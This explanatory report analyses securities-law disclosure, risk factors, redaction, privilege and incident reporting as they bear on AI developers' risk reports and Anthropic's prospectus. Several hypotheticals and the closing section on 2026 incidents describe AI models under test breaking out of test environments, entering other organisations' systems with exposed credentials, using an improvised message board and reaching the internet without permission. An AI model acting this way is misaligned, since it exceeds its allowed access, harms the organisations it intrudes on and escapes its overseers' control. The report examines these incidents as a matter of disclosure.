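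Other courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are warnings about the future, not statements about what has or hasn't happened. The Supreme Court heard argument in Facebook's case in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal later that month without settling the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands in California and the other western states.

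Suppose a developer puts this invented sentence in its prospectus:

> If one of our models gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems, we could face lawsuits and lose customers.

If no model has ever done this, the sentence is fine. If a model did it three months ago and the developer knows, the sentence is probably misleading in the Ninth Circuit, provided the incident was serious enough to matter to investors. Under *Facebook*, this is true even if nobody has sued and no customer has left. In the Sixth Circuit, the developer could argue that it had only described a future risk.

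If the model escaped its test environment but reached only the developer's other machines, the event in the warning would not have occurred, so the Ninth Circuit's rulings would apply less easily. An investor could argue that the near miss made the danger much more likely, but that argument is closer to the reasoning in *Basic* and harder to prove.

The developer could avoid most of this trouble with a short correction:

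> One of our models gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems in August. Similar incidents could lead to lawsuits or lost customers.

The new version doesn't name the victim or explain how the model got in, so the developer can still protect its trade secrets and avoid helping other attackers. In its edit of 2 November, Anthropic likewise tells investors that it failed to notice an acceleration in time but reveals nothing about how its models improved.

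### The investor and the safety researcher

Anthropic's test for a "significantly redacted" risk report is worded similarly to the materiality test, with a safety researcher in place of the investor, but the two tests differ in most other respects.

| | Securities law | Anthropic's redaction test |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined reader | Reasonable investor | Reasonable external safety researcher |
| What the reader is judging | Whether to buy, sell or vote | The overall level of risk |
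| Information taken into account | Everything publicly available | The public version of the report |
| Omissions covered | Any that make a statement misleading, plus missing facts that rules require in a registration statement | Redactions only |
| Who decides | A judge or jury, if someone sues | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust |
| Consequence | Damages or a penalty | An external review, if the report also covers a highly capable model |

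Anthropic's test is harder to meet than the securities law test in one way, because the missing information must be so important that readers can't judge the conclusion without it. But it is stricter on the company in another way, because it depends on "a reader of only the public version". In a securities case, Anthropic could point out that METR had published a warning about the redacted evidence. Under the policy, a helpful review by METR would not make the report any less redacted.

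Different facts also matter under each test. A safety researcher would want to know the 30% error rate in the invented biology example, but an investor might not care unless the mistake was likely to lead to a lawsuit, a recall or a delayed release. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter. An investor would want to know this because it helps to explain the company's operating loss, but it would be of little use to a researcher judging whether the company's models are dangerous.

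A few facts, including the research threshold, matter to both investors and researchers. An investor may expect faster product development and stricter rules, while a researcher sees less time to find out whether new models are safe. This overlap is probably why the prospectus contained safety news that Anthropic had not announced elsewhere. The disclosure was partly luck, because securities law would have given Anthropic little reason to mention the threshold if meeting it had had no plausible effect on the business.

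### Harm to people who own no shares

The investor's test fails when a catastrophe would harm outsiders far more than shareholders. In a second example, the invented developer is still worth $200 billion, and there is a one in a thousand chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe that bankrupts it and does $2 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $200 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. The expected loss to everyone else is $2 billion, ten times as much. If the catastrophe did $20 trillion of damage instead, the expected loss to outsiders would be $20 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss would still be $200 million.

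A court could still find the risk material because it would destroy the company, and Anthropic did warn investors about existential risk. But once a company has disclosed that its technology could cause a catastrophe, the details a researcher would need to estimate the odds may add little to what an investor needs to know. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers the risks to shareholders at great length but has little on the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti calls for a second kind of prospectus for AI. Anthropic's risk reports already serve part of that purpose, though nothing like section 11 liability applies to them.

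Investors' interests may be wider than this, because many people own shares through funds that hold most of the market. A catastrophe that hurt other companies would cost these investors far more than their stake in one developer. Courts, however, usually consider what matters to an investor in the particular company.

The other reason is specific to Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic put this on the cover of the prospectus. Someone who bought shares because of that promise could reasonably want to know about dangers to the public, even ones that would never affect the share price. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument,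 and buyers might struggle to show a financial loss even if it did.

The Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that only those who bought or sold the shares can sue under Rule 10b-5. If a model attacked a hospital after its developer had hidden an earlier attack from investors, shareholders might recover their losses under securities law, but the hospital would have to sue on other grounds.

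### Other developers' filings

Few filings are directly comparable with Anthropic's. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic was the first of several American AI companies racing to go public to publish a prospectus, so investors in October had no OpenAI prospectus to compare it with. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares companies' risk factors by length. Anthropic's came to about 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012, long before it trained models of this kind.

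Other large developers belong to companies that were already publicly traded. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2018 that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges. Microsoft warned in its report for the year to June 2024 that its training methods might be flawed and that AI could generate harmful content. Neither warning was tied to a threshold the company had set for itself, so investors could not use it to tell whether the risk was getting closer.

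Company size explains part of the difference. Under *Basic*, an event's importance depends on the company as a whole. A model incident that costs $5 billion would take 2.5% off the value of the hypothetical $200 billion developer, but only about 0.1% off a $4 trillion company that also sells advertising and cloud computing. The larger company could reasonably treat the incident as immaterial, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

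## Boilerplate risk factors and redacted contracts in US company filings

Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors are unusual mainly for their length. Every large company listed in the United States publishes an annual list of risk factors, and many also file contracts with some terms removed. Economists and lawyers have studied thousands of these documents. AI safety reports are too new and too few for similar statistical study, so company filings are probably the best evidence on what happens when companies decide for themselves how specific to be.

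### Why the lists are so long

Until 2005, the SEC required companies to disclose risk factors only in prospectuses. It then extended the requirement to annual (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports. Atkins, now the SEC chairman, supported the change as a commissioner. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalls expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, examined 427 S&P 500 companies, whose latest risk factor sections averaged 14.3 pages and 32 factors.

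These sections are so long in large part because warnings protect companies from lawsuits. Under a 1995 statute, investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast that proves wrong if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied it. Courts had already developed a similar rule, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a clear enough warning can stop an optimistic forecast from being misleading. The statute doesn't cover forecasts in an IPO, so Anthropic could rely only on the court doctrine this autumn. That may partly explain why its lawyers were so thorough.

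Suppose a lawyer charges $2,000 to draft a paragraph about a remote risk, and the paragraph would save the company $20 million in a lawsuit if the risk materialised. Including it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that happening exceeds 1 in 10,000, though hardly any investor wants to read about risks that small. Lists of risk factors tend to grow because keeping the paragraph next year costs almost nothing, while deleting it could look careless if the event then occurred. Eric Juergens, a corporate lawyer, compares risk factors to "a free insurance policy" in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). Atkins complained in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Eyes More Limited Corporate Risk Reporting* (2025) that cautious lawyers "dump the kitchen sink in".

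The statute requires meaningful warnings, so boilerplate shouldn't earn this protection, but in practice a vague warning poses little danger to a company. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes a federal court's 2024 remark that rulings upholding fraud claims based on the text of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon". The main exceptions are cases like those against Alphabet and Facebook, where the company described something as a possibility after it had happened.

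### Attempts to shorten them

The SEC tried to curb boilerplate risk factors in 2020. According to Akin Gump's *SEC Votes to Adopt Rule Amendments to Modernize Disclosures*, companies must now disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, group them under headings and put generic risks at the end. If the risk factor section exceeds 15 pages, they must add a summary of up to two pages.

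The average list of risk factors for S&P 500 companies still grew, from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government. About 28% of the companies that Kingsley and Jaconi studied include a summary, which means many of them chose to write two more pages rather than cut the rest. Nearly a third have used a "general risk factors" heading every year since the reform, although the SEC discourages generic risks. In the latest reports, 75 companies put at least 20 risk factors under a single heading, which is too many for the heading to be of much use to readers.

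Companies must also update their risk factors in quarterly reports if their risks change materially. Kingsley and Jaconi checked the first quarterly reports that 427 companies filed after 2 April 2025, when American trade policy was changing abruptly, and 333 of the companies reported no changes to their risk factors. That was probably right for some, because their annual reports already mentioned tariffs or they traded little abroad. But a warning general enough to cover every future tariff never needs updating, so vague drafting in the annual report also reduces what a company has to tell investors later.

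Atkins suggested two remedies in February. First, companies could refer to a common list of risks that affect nearly every company, such as natural disasters and new laws, instead of writing their own. Second, a safe harbour would prevent investors from suing a company for failing to mention the effects of well-publicised events likely to affect most companies. The US Chamber of Commerce supports the safe harbour. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do about it. The pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that defensive boilerplate is useless to investors, but opposed the common list.

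Norges Bank's objection is especially strong for AI. "AI systems may malfunction or be misused" is true of almost any company that uses them, so it would be an obvious entry for a common list. A frontier developer would still be expected to add its own material risks, but the general entry would make a thin addition look more complete than it was. Neither remedy has yet become a rule. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a November proposal to amend the same set of regulations, covers executive pay and would not change the risk factor rule.

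Another proposal, which the SEC issued in May, would go much further by exempting most companies from several disclosure duties. They could omit risk factors from their annual and quarterly reports, which only the smallest companies may do now. The exemption would cover 80.8% of public companies, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026). It would also cover any company that has filed reports for less than five years, however large, which Cleary (2026) calls a guaranteed "on-ramp".

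Anthropic would qualify for the exemption until at least late 2031, even though the shares it sold were worth about $68 billion at the offer price and the ordinary cut-off would be $2 billion of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that the proposal would exempt many large companies. His examples include GE Vernova, which has $144 billion of publicly held shares and already complies with the full rules.

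If Anthropic were exempt, it would probably keep publishing some risk factors, because it would still want their protection against lawsuits, but it could choose which ones. If it left out a serious danger and made no related claim, the SEC could no longer accuse it of breaking the risk factor rule, and under *Macquarie* investors could not sue over the omission.

### How to measure specificity

Critics of boilerplate need a way to recognise it across thousands of documents. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money in the risk factor section, then divided the total by the number of words in the section. Four invented sentences show how the measure works and how it can go wrong.

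| Sentence | Specific items | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our models could behave in unexpected ways and harm our business. | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| In August 2026, one of our models gained access to Northgate Hospital's network in Leeds, and we paid $2 million in compensation. | 4 | 22 | 0.18 |
| Our biology test misses 30% of the dangerous questions a model can answer. | 1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| On 3 March, our London office held a meeting. | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |

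The measure correctly separates the vague warning from the hospital incident. But it gives the highest score to a worthless sentence about a meeting, and a low score to the sentence about the biology test, which would matter most to a safety researcher. These errors may partly cancel out over a whole section of a filing, because few companies fill their risk factors with descriptions of meetings, though they might start to if they were graded on the score.

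Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) added measures based on comparing documents. They treated text as boilerplate if it contained phrases that many other companies also used, and as "sticky" if the company had carried it over from the previous year. These measures are harder to satisfy by adding names and dates, but they can still miss uninformative text, because a sentence can be unique to one company and tell the reader nothing.

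A newer approach uses a language model to classify each passage by its content. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) did this for 9,821 British annual reports, counting a passage as substantive if it gave specific mechanisms, controls or targets. This method comes closest to measuring what a human reader wants to know, and it works on thousands of reports, but the results depend on which details the model classifies as specific.

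### Whether investors learn anything

Early research suggested that companies tailored their risk sections to their own circumstances rather than simply copying each other's lists. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined annual reports for 2005 to 2008, the first years of the new duty. They sorted the words in each risk section by type of risk, such as financial, legal or tax, and compared the results with the risks the company faced. Riskier companies wrote more, and they wrote most about the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Share prices also reflected the information.

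Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences with risk-related words in annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When a company's count rose, its share price became more volatile, trading increased, and analysts' forecasts moved further apart. Investors seem to have concluded that the company was riskier. The response was weaker when a company's increase differed from the changes at other companies in its industry that year. Kravet and Muslu took this as support for the critics of boilerplate, because one would expect a stronger response if those differences contained real news about the company.

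Hope and colleagues applied their measure of specificity to reports from 2006 to 2011 and found that the market reacted more strongly when the risk section was more specific, even after they allowed for its length. Analysts also assessed a company's risks better when it wrote specifically. Companies therefore benefit somewhat from being specific, although the lawyers drafting the report may notice this benefit less than the risk of a lawsuit.

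The threat of lawsuits can improve risk factors as well as pad them. Before 2005, many companies voluntarily included risk factors in their annual reports to earn the protection of the 1995 statute. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found that companies facing a high risk of litigation disclosed more risk factors, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than those facing a low risk. After the SEC made disclosure compulsory, the low-risk companies narrowed the gap. The threat of being sued over a useless warning seems to have improved the voluntary warnings, so a safe harbour that removed the threat might shorten the lists without making them more informative.

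Dyer and colleagues found that the median length of annual reports roughly doubled between 1996 and 2013, from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate, repetition and text carried over from earlier years all increased, while specificity and readability fell. They used a statistical method to sort the text into 150 topics by which words occur together, and three topics accounted for almost all the growth: risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that investors reacted to unexpected risk disclosures before the 2008 financial crisis but much less, if at all, afterwards. They attribute the change to companies adding risks that weren't material in response to the greater danger of lawsuits. Campbell and colleagues' results came from the first four years of the rule, so both findings can be right.

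Changes to even boilerplate risk factors can be informative. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared each company's filings from 1995 to 2014 with its own earlier ones, using simple measures of how many words two documents share. Companies that had changed their text substantially went on to have lower profits, more bad news and more bankruptcies than companies that had left it alone. The effect was largest for the risk factor section. An investor who bought the companies with unchanged risk sections and bet against those with heavily changed ones would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict.

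Prices hardly moved when the filings came out, then adjusted over the following months. Professional investors with billions of dollars at stake could have compared each filing with the previous year's on the day it was published, but on the whole they didn't. Readers missed the changes because each year's document consisted largely of text they had seen before.

### What companies write about AI

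Companies have quickly added AI to these lists. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. Autonomy's *Their capital at risk* (2025) found that 380 companies in the S&P 500 had added or expanded an AI risk in a single year.

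In the 2024 reports, 26% of all companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not where they described their business. They may be right to worry about a competitor's AI or about fraud, but their lawyers may also have added a fashionable topic to be safe. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues then read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. Many were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

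*The AI Risk Observatory* finds steep growth in AI risk disclosure in British company reports if any mention of a risk counts. If only substantive mentions count, the growth almost disappears, and just 4.3% of reports had one in 2025. The study's model classed a passage as describing harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports. The study attributes this low number to where companies report incidents rather than to incidents being rare.

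Researchers disagree about which AI risks companies mention most. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that legal and competitive risks were the most common. According to Morrison (2025), in *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure*, the business research group The Conference Board put reputational risks well ahead, but it counted failures in adopting AI and problems with consumer-facing products as reputational. A sentence such as "our AI tools could give wrong answers" could describe a legal, technical or reputational risk, and companies often don't write enough to show which they mean.

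### Redacted contracts

American companies must also file their important contracts with the SEC. For an AI developer, these might include deals to rent computing power or license data. A company can remove terms that would help its competitors, and the SEC changed the process for doing so in 2019 when it simplified its disclosure rules.

Before then, a company had to send the full contract to SEC staff, explain why each passage should stay secret, and wait for a decision. Approval usually protected a passage only for a fixed period. Now the company can redact passages without applying, and the redactions don't expire. It must mark each gap and state on the first page that it has left something out, but it doesn't have to send the full text or its reasons unless staff ask. If staff aren't convinced, they can require it to restore the passage.

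| | Contracts before 2019 | Contracts now | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ground | Disclosure would cause competitive harm | Company treats the information as private or confidential | Intellectual property, including other confidential business information |
| May it remove material facts? | No | No | Yes |
| Gaps marked? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider who reads the full text | SEC staff, in advance | SEC staff, if they ask | External reviewer, for some reports |
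| Who can order publication? | SEC staff | SEC staff | Nobody outside the company |

In 2021, the SEC again loosened the commercial test for redacting contracts. Companies previously had to show that disclosure would likely cause competitive harm, but now the information only has to be of a kind they normally keep private. Almost any contract price would meet this test, so the main limit on redaction is the rule against removing material terms. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule.

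Evidence on which companies redact suggests that many have real secrets. Verrecchia and Weber (2006) found redaction more common in competitive industries, where rivals could use the terms, and less common when a company needed to raise money and so had reason to be open. When companies redacted, the gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares widened because traders worried that others knew more than they did. Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016) found that nearly 40% of companies going public redacted something. These companies sold their shares at a bigger discount to the later market price, so the secrecy cost their owners money.

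Other companies seem to use redaction to hide bad news. Bao, Kim and Su (2022) used unusually high short selling as a sign that managers knew bad news before the public did. They estimated how much short selling each company's public characteristics would predict. Any excess suggested that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had found a problem that was not yet widely known. Companies with more excess short selling asked the SEC to keep more contract terms secret, especially when they had weak outside monitoring, a low risk of lawsuits, and executives whose pay depended heavily on the share price.

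Redacting companies with high unexplained short selling later performed worse and were more prone to sudden falls in their share price. So even if short sellers simply distrusted companies that redact, their distrust had some basis. This is consistent with the evidence that many companies have real secrets, and it is roughly what the theory of silence predicts.

Bao and colleagues studied applications under the old system, in which SEC staff could read the whole contract and refuse the request. Staff apparently missed some concealment. They judge whether a term is material from the contract and the company's explanation, and a manager who knows that a customer is about to leave can present a cancellation clause as routine. The present system drops this review in most cases, so hiding bad news should be easier, though researchers have had less time to measure the effect. But staff no longer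 spend hours on thousands of harmless requests and could concentrate on suspicious ones.

### Whether stronger trade secret law reduces disclosure

A company may disclose little because it has secrets, because it has bad news or because it is badly run, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers can partly solve this problem by studying changes in state trade secret law. States have strengthened these laws at different times, for reasons that have little to do with any one company's disclosures, so researchers can compare how disclosure changed at companies in those states with how it changed at similar companies elsewhere.

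Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) studied the effects of a court doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge stop an employee from taking a job with a competitor if the work would unavoidably draw on the old employer's secrets. After a state's courts adopted it, companies there became less willing to name their major customers in their filings, probably because competitors had partly relied on hiring people to find out who bought what. Once that became harder, a customer's name in a public filing would have been more useful to competitors, and publishing it more harmful to the company.

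Glaeser (2018) studied the spread of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act from state to state. When the Act led companies to rely more on secrecy, they disclosed less about their innovations but gave investors more information of other kinds, such as earnings forecasts, apparently to compensate.

Both findings are relevant to AI developers. If a developer behaves like Glaeser's companies, it could add pages on subjects that reveal no proprietary information, such as how politely its model declines requests, while saying less about how it tests for dangerous abilities. A grader who counted topics might rate the longer document as more open.

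Li and colleagues' result suggests the opposite about California, where most of the leading American developers are based. The state rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine and refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Researchers often move between the companies and take much of what they know with them. A passage in a safety report should therefore reveal less to competitors there than in a state where employees are tied to one employer. This is a reason for some scepticism when a developer says that a general description of its tests would give away a secret. The scepticism applies less to exact figures, such as forecasts for an unfinished model, because fewer people know them and a former employee's memory of them soon goes out of date.

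### What carries over to AI safety reports

Investors can pay less for a company's shares when its disclosures are vague, without having to prove that it is hiding something or persuade a regulator to act. Companies that redact go public at a bigger discount, which gives a company with no real secret a reason not to redact. Someone who lives near a hospital that an AI model might attack has no comparable way to penalize the developer for a vague risk report, and may not even be one of its customers.

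Anthropic's listing adds only a little pressure for specific disclosure. Shareholders might value the shares less if a redaction seemed to conceal a coming lawsuit or a delayed model. But they may well welcome a redaction that protects a commercial lead, even if it hides a danger to other people. Large customers, insurers and governments that buy AI models are better placed to demand specifics, because each can refuse a contract. They can get the answers privately, though, without the company disclosing them to other readers.

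The listing could also make the risk reports themselves vaguer. The 1995 statute can now protect Anthropic's forecasts if meaningful warnings accompany them, and investors could sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a misleading sentence in a risk report. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have the same reason to add general cautions to a risk report as to an annual report. The law doesn't require those warnings to be vague. Nelson and Pritchard's high-risk companies wrote clearer warnings, and "our estimate is just below two and could well be above it" would protect Anthropic better than a page on the general uncertainty of forecasts.

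The ban on redacting material terms would be easier to carry over to AI regulation than the share price would. A state could let a developer redact a trade secret only if a safety researcher wouldn't need it to judge the report's conclusion. This would resemble Hattingh's override and face the same constitutional objections. It might also be difficult in practice, because under the contract rule companies decide for themselves what is material, and Bao and colleagues' results suggest that some decided wrongly even when an official was going to read the full text.

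Comparing versions takes less work and needs nobody's permission. Zinner used the same method as Cohen and colleagues on Anthropic's three draft prospectuses and found the safety news in a few altered sentences. Anyone can compare successive risk reports or safety frameworks automatically, and a developer could save readers the trouble by publishing a marked-up copy with each new version. The method finds only what a developer wrote and later changed, so it would miss a test that no version mentioned. It would also be less useful if drafters knew that readers were looking for edits and began to spread a change over several reports.

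## Lawsuits, legal privilege and the reporting of incidents

Comparing versions only works if something has been written down. American lawyers often advise companies not to commission a written report after a serious failure, because an opponent in a lawsuit might obtain it. These lawyers have the most experience with data breaches, in which hackers steal customers' records, the company has to find out how, and the customers sue. A developer whose model breaks into another organisation's systems faces many of the same choices.

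### What privilege covers

American companies rely on two protections. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It can extend to communications with an expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice, such as an accountant who explains a client's books. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker, because an opponent can overcome it by showing that they have a substantial need for the document and no other reasonable way to get the same information.

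Neither protects the underlying facts. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that a company may refuse to reveal what an employee told its lawyers, but the employee must still answer questions about what happened. Otherwise a company could keep any fact secret by telling it to a lawyer.

Suppose a developer's model enters a hospital's network and the hospital sues.

| Material | Can the developer withhold it from the hospital? |
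|---|---|
| Transcripts of the model's actions, server logs | No, because its ordinary operations produced them |
| Engineers' review of what went wrong | Probably not, because the developer needed one anyway |
| Lawyer's memo on the developer's liability | Yes, unless it has waived privilege |
| Report by a security firm that the lawyer hired | It depends on why the developer wanted the report |

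The two protections also differ in how easily a company waives them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that disclosure to any third party can waive attorney–client privilege, while work product usually stays protected unless it reaches an adversary. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a document to the police or a regulator must then give it to opponents in private lawsuits too. Two federal laws let companies share some cybersecurity information through official channels without waiving protection, but sharing it with a safety reviewer such as METR would probably not qualify. The risk of waiver helps explain why Anthropic reserves the right to withhold legally protected material even from its external reviewers.

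### Capital One and Clark Hill

Most of the disputes concern the security firm's report. In July 2019 the bank Capital One confirmed that a hacker had stolen the data of about 100 million customers. The bank hired a law firm, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. When customers sued, the bank claimed that Mandiant's report was protected work product. In *In re Capital One* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over.

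The court accepted that a lawsuit was very likely when Mandiant started work. But the bank also had to show that it would not have obtained essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it failed to do so. It had already hired Mandiant for the same services in January 2019, six months before it confirmed the breach, and the new agreement mainly put the lawyers in charge. The lawyers also passed the report to the bank's board, its regulators, its auditor and dozens of employees.

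In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), heard in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a law firm that hackers attacked in 2017 argued that it had run two separate investigations. Clark Hill said its usual security company dealt with the attack so that business could continue, while another, Duff & Phelps, worked only for its outside lawyers. A court in Minnesota had accepted a similar arrangement after a breach at the retailer Target. But the judge in Clark Hill's case found no evidence that the usual company had ever reported on how the breach happened. The firm had also refused to answer a former client's questions about the cause, on the ground that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. The judge ordered it to answer and to hand over Duff & Phelps's report.

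Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security. This suggested to the judge that the firm had wanted technical expertise more than legal advice. The report had therefore never been privileged, so the judge did not need to decide whether showing it to the FBI would have waived privilege.

In both cases the company had to prove its claim of privilege, and in the Clark Hill case the judge read the report privately before ruling. The rulings helped customers find out why their data had been stolen. But they could also encourage companies to write less useful reports, because the features that made these reports useful for preventing another breach had also counted against keeping them secret. After the Clark Hill ruling, a post on LexBlog advised companies to leave recommendations for repairs out of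 a report meant for litigation and to show it only to people who needed it for legal advice. It also warned that sharing the report with law enforcement might waive privilege.

### Reports that nobody writes

To learn how such advice affects investigations, Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half routinely told security firms not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer had obtained written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and at most about 25% of the time after it.

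When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually help shape it. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to describe a server as vulnerable.

Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a report lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, the victims of the next breach can point to the six it didn't make. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough, but investigators mostly disagreed. One pointed out that a client who had to block or allow 7,000 internet addresses would need the list in writing. Oral advice is also lost when the employees who heard it leave, and an IT department can't use a conversation from last year to argue for a bigger budget.

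Some lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company's security had been good. The worst failures therefore tend to be the least documented. According to the economists' unravelling argument, outsiders should treat a missing report as bad news, but they often can't tell whether a company is withholding a report or never had one. Having no report is also worse for readers than having a redacted one, because a regulator or an external reviewer can still read the redacted passages if the company lets them or the law requires it.

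Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They did not speak to companies' own general counsel, and investigators have a commercial interest in writing reports. But the lawyers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often they avoided written records, and nearly everyone interviewed agreed that avoiding them had some downside.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting a company's analysis of a breach while forcing it to disclose more of the facts. Their new privilege would apply whether or not the company had hired a lawyer, and would cover discussions among its own technical staff. The company could share the material with insurers, regulators or business partners without waiving the privilege. Security work done before the breach would get no new protection, because the interviews gave little evidence that fear of lawsuits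 was harming that work. Courts might also stop plaintiffs from using a company's repairs as proof that it had been careless earlier, as they already do when a company fixes a dangerous product.

In return, a company that suffered a serious breach would have to report how the attackers got in and what defences it had. Schwarcz and colleagues note that the company would still choose which data to collect and which analyses to run, so they also suggest tools that would preserve the evidence automatically. This should be easier for AI developers, whose systems can record everything a model does, but they still have to keep the records and read them.

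### Pending lawsuits in company accounts

If a failure leads to a lawsuit, a listed company also has to decide what to tell investors. Under the American accounting rule ASC 450, what it must report depends on how likely it is to lose. If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company must deduct the amount from its profits immediately. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe the case and either estimate the loss or state that it can't. It usually doesn't have to report a loss if the chance of one is remote.

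Suppose the developer expects to lose the hospital's lawsuit and to pay between $50 million and $400 million, with no figure in that range more likely than another. It deducts the minimum, $50 million, and discloses that it could lose up to $350 million more. A developer that decides it can't make an estimate gives no figure, and outsiders can't easily dispute that decision.

The rule requires even less disclosure when a possible claimant shows no sign of knowing about the harm. The company then has to disclose the possible claim only if it is probable that the claim will be made and at least reasonably possible that it will lead to a loss. A listed developer whose model had entered another company's systems unnoticed might therefore have nothing to report under ASC 450, although the materiality test would still apply to what the developer told investors.

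The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rule, tried to require more detail in 2008. Its proposal would have made companies disclose the amount claimed or, if the claim named no amount, their best estimate of the maximum loss. They could have combined the figures for several cases and, in rare circumstances, left out information that would have damaged their defence. Companies and lawyers objected strongly. In 2010 the board proposed relying more on facts that were already public, but it also wanted listed companies to publish a table of the sums they had set aside. This met similar opposition, and the board abandoned the project in 2012.

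The main objection was that the figures would reveal a company's litigation strategy. If the hospital would have settled for $30 million but learns that the developer has set aside $50 million, it has no reason to accept less than $50 million. The estimate also reflects the lawyers' private view of the case, so a company that had to explain it might reveal their advice. The objection is good when a company faces one large lawsuit but much weaker when it faces 500 similar claims, because the total reveals little about the value of any single claim.

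Fesler and Hagler (1989) and Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer (2010) tested the existing rule by taking large legal losses and checking the companies' earlier accounts. Both found cases in which companies had given investors no estimate before the loss, and some in which they had given no warning. These findings suggest that investors can't rely on the accounts for warning of such losses. They don't prove that the companies broke the rule, because the researchers selected cases that ended badly, and a company may have had good reason to expect to win.

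### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers had to make similar decisions this summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Mainly 11–13 July | From April |
| Developer detected it | 19 July | 24 July |
| Developer began telling victims | 20 July | 27 July |
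| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies published quickly once they knew, OpenAI after two days and Anthropic after six. Most of the delay came before they noticed the incidents. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search 141,006 test runs, and by then the earliest was about three months old. Two of the three victims had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case.

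Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and promised more when the investigation was complete. It added details on 28 July, including that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) reported that details were emerging piecemeal and that OpenAI faced pressure from across the industry to publish more.

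OpenAI disclosed the most awkward facts on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent (a model working on its own) using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to an alert on 27 June, after which the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The technical report also records that OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

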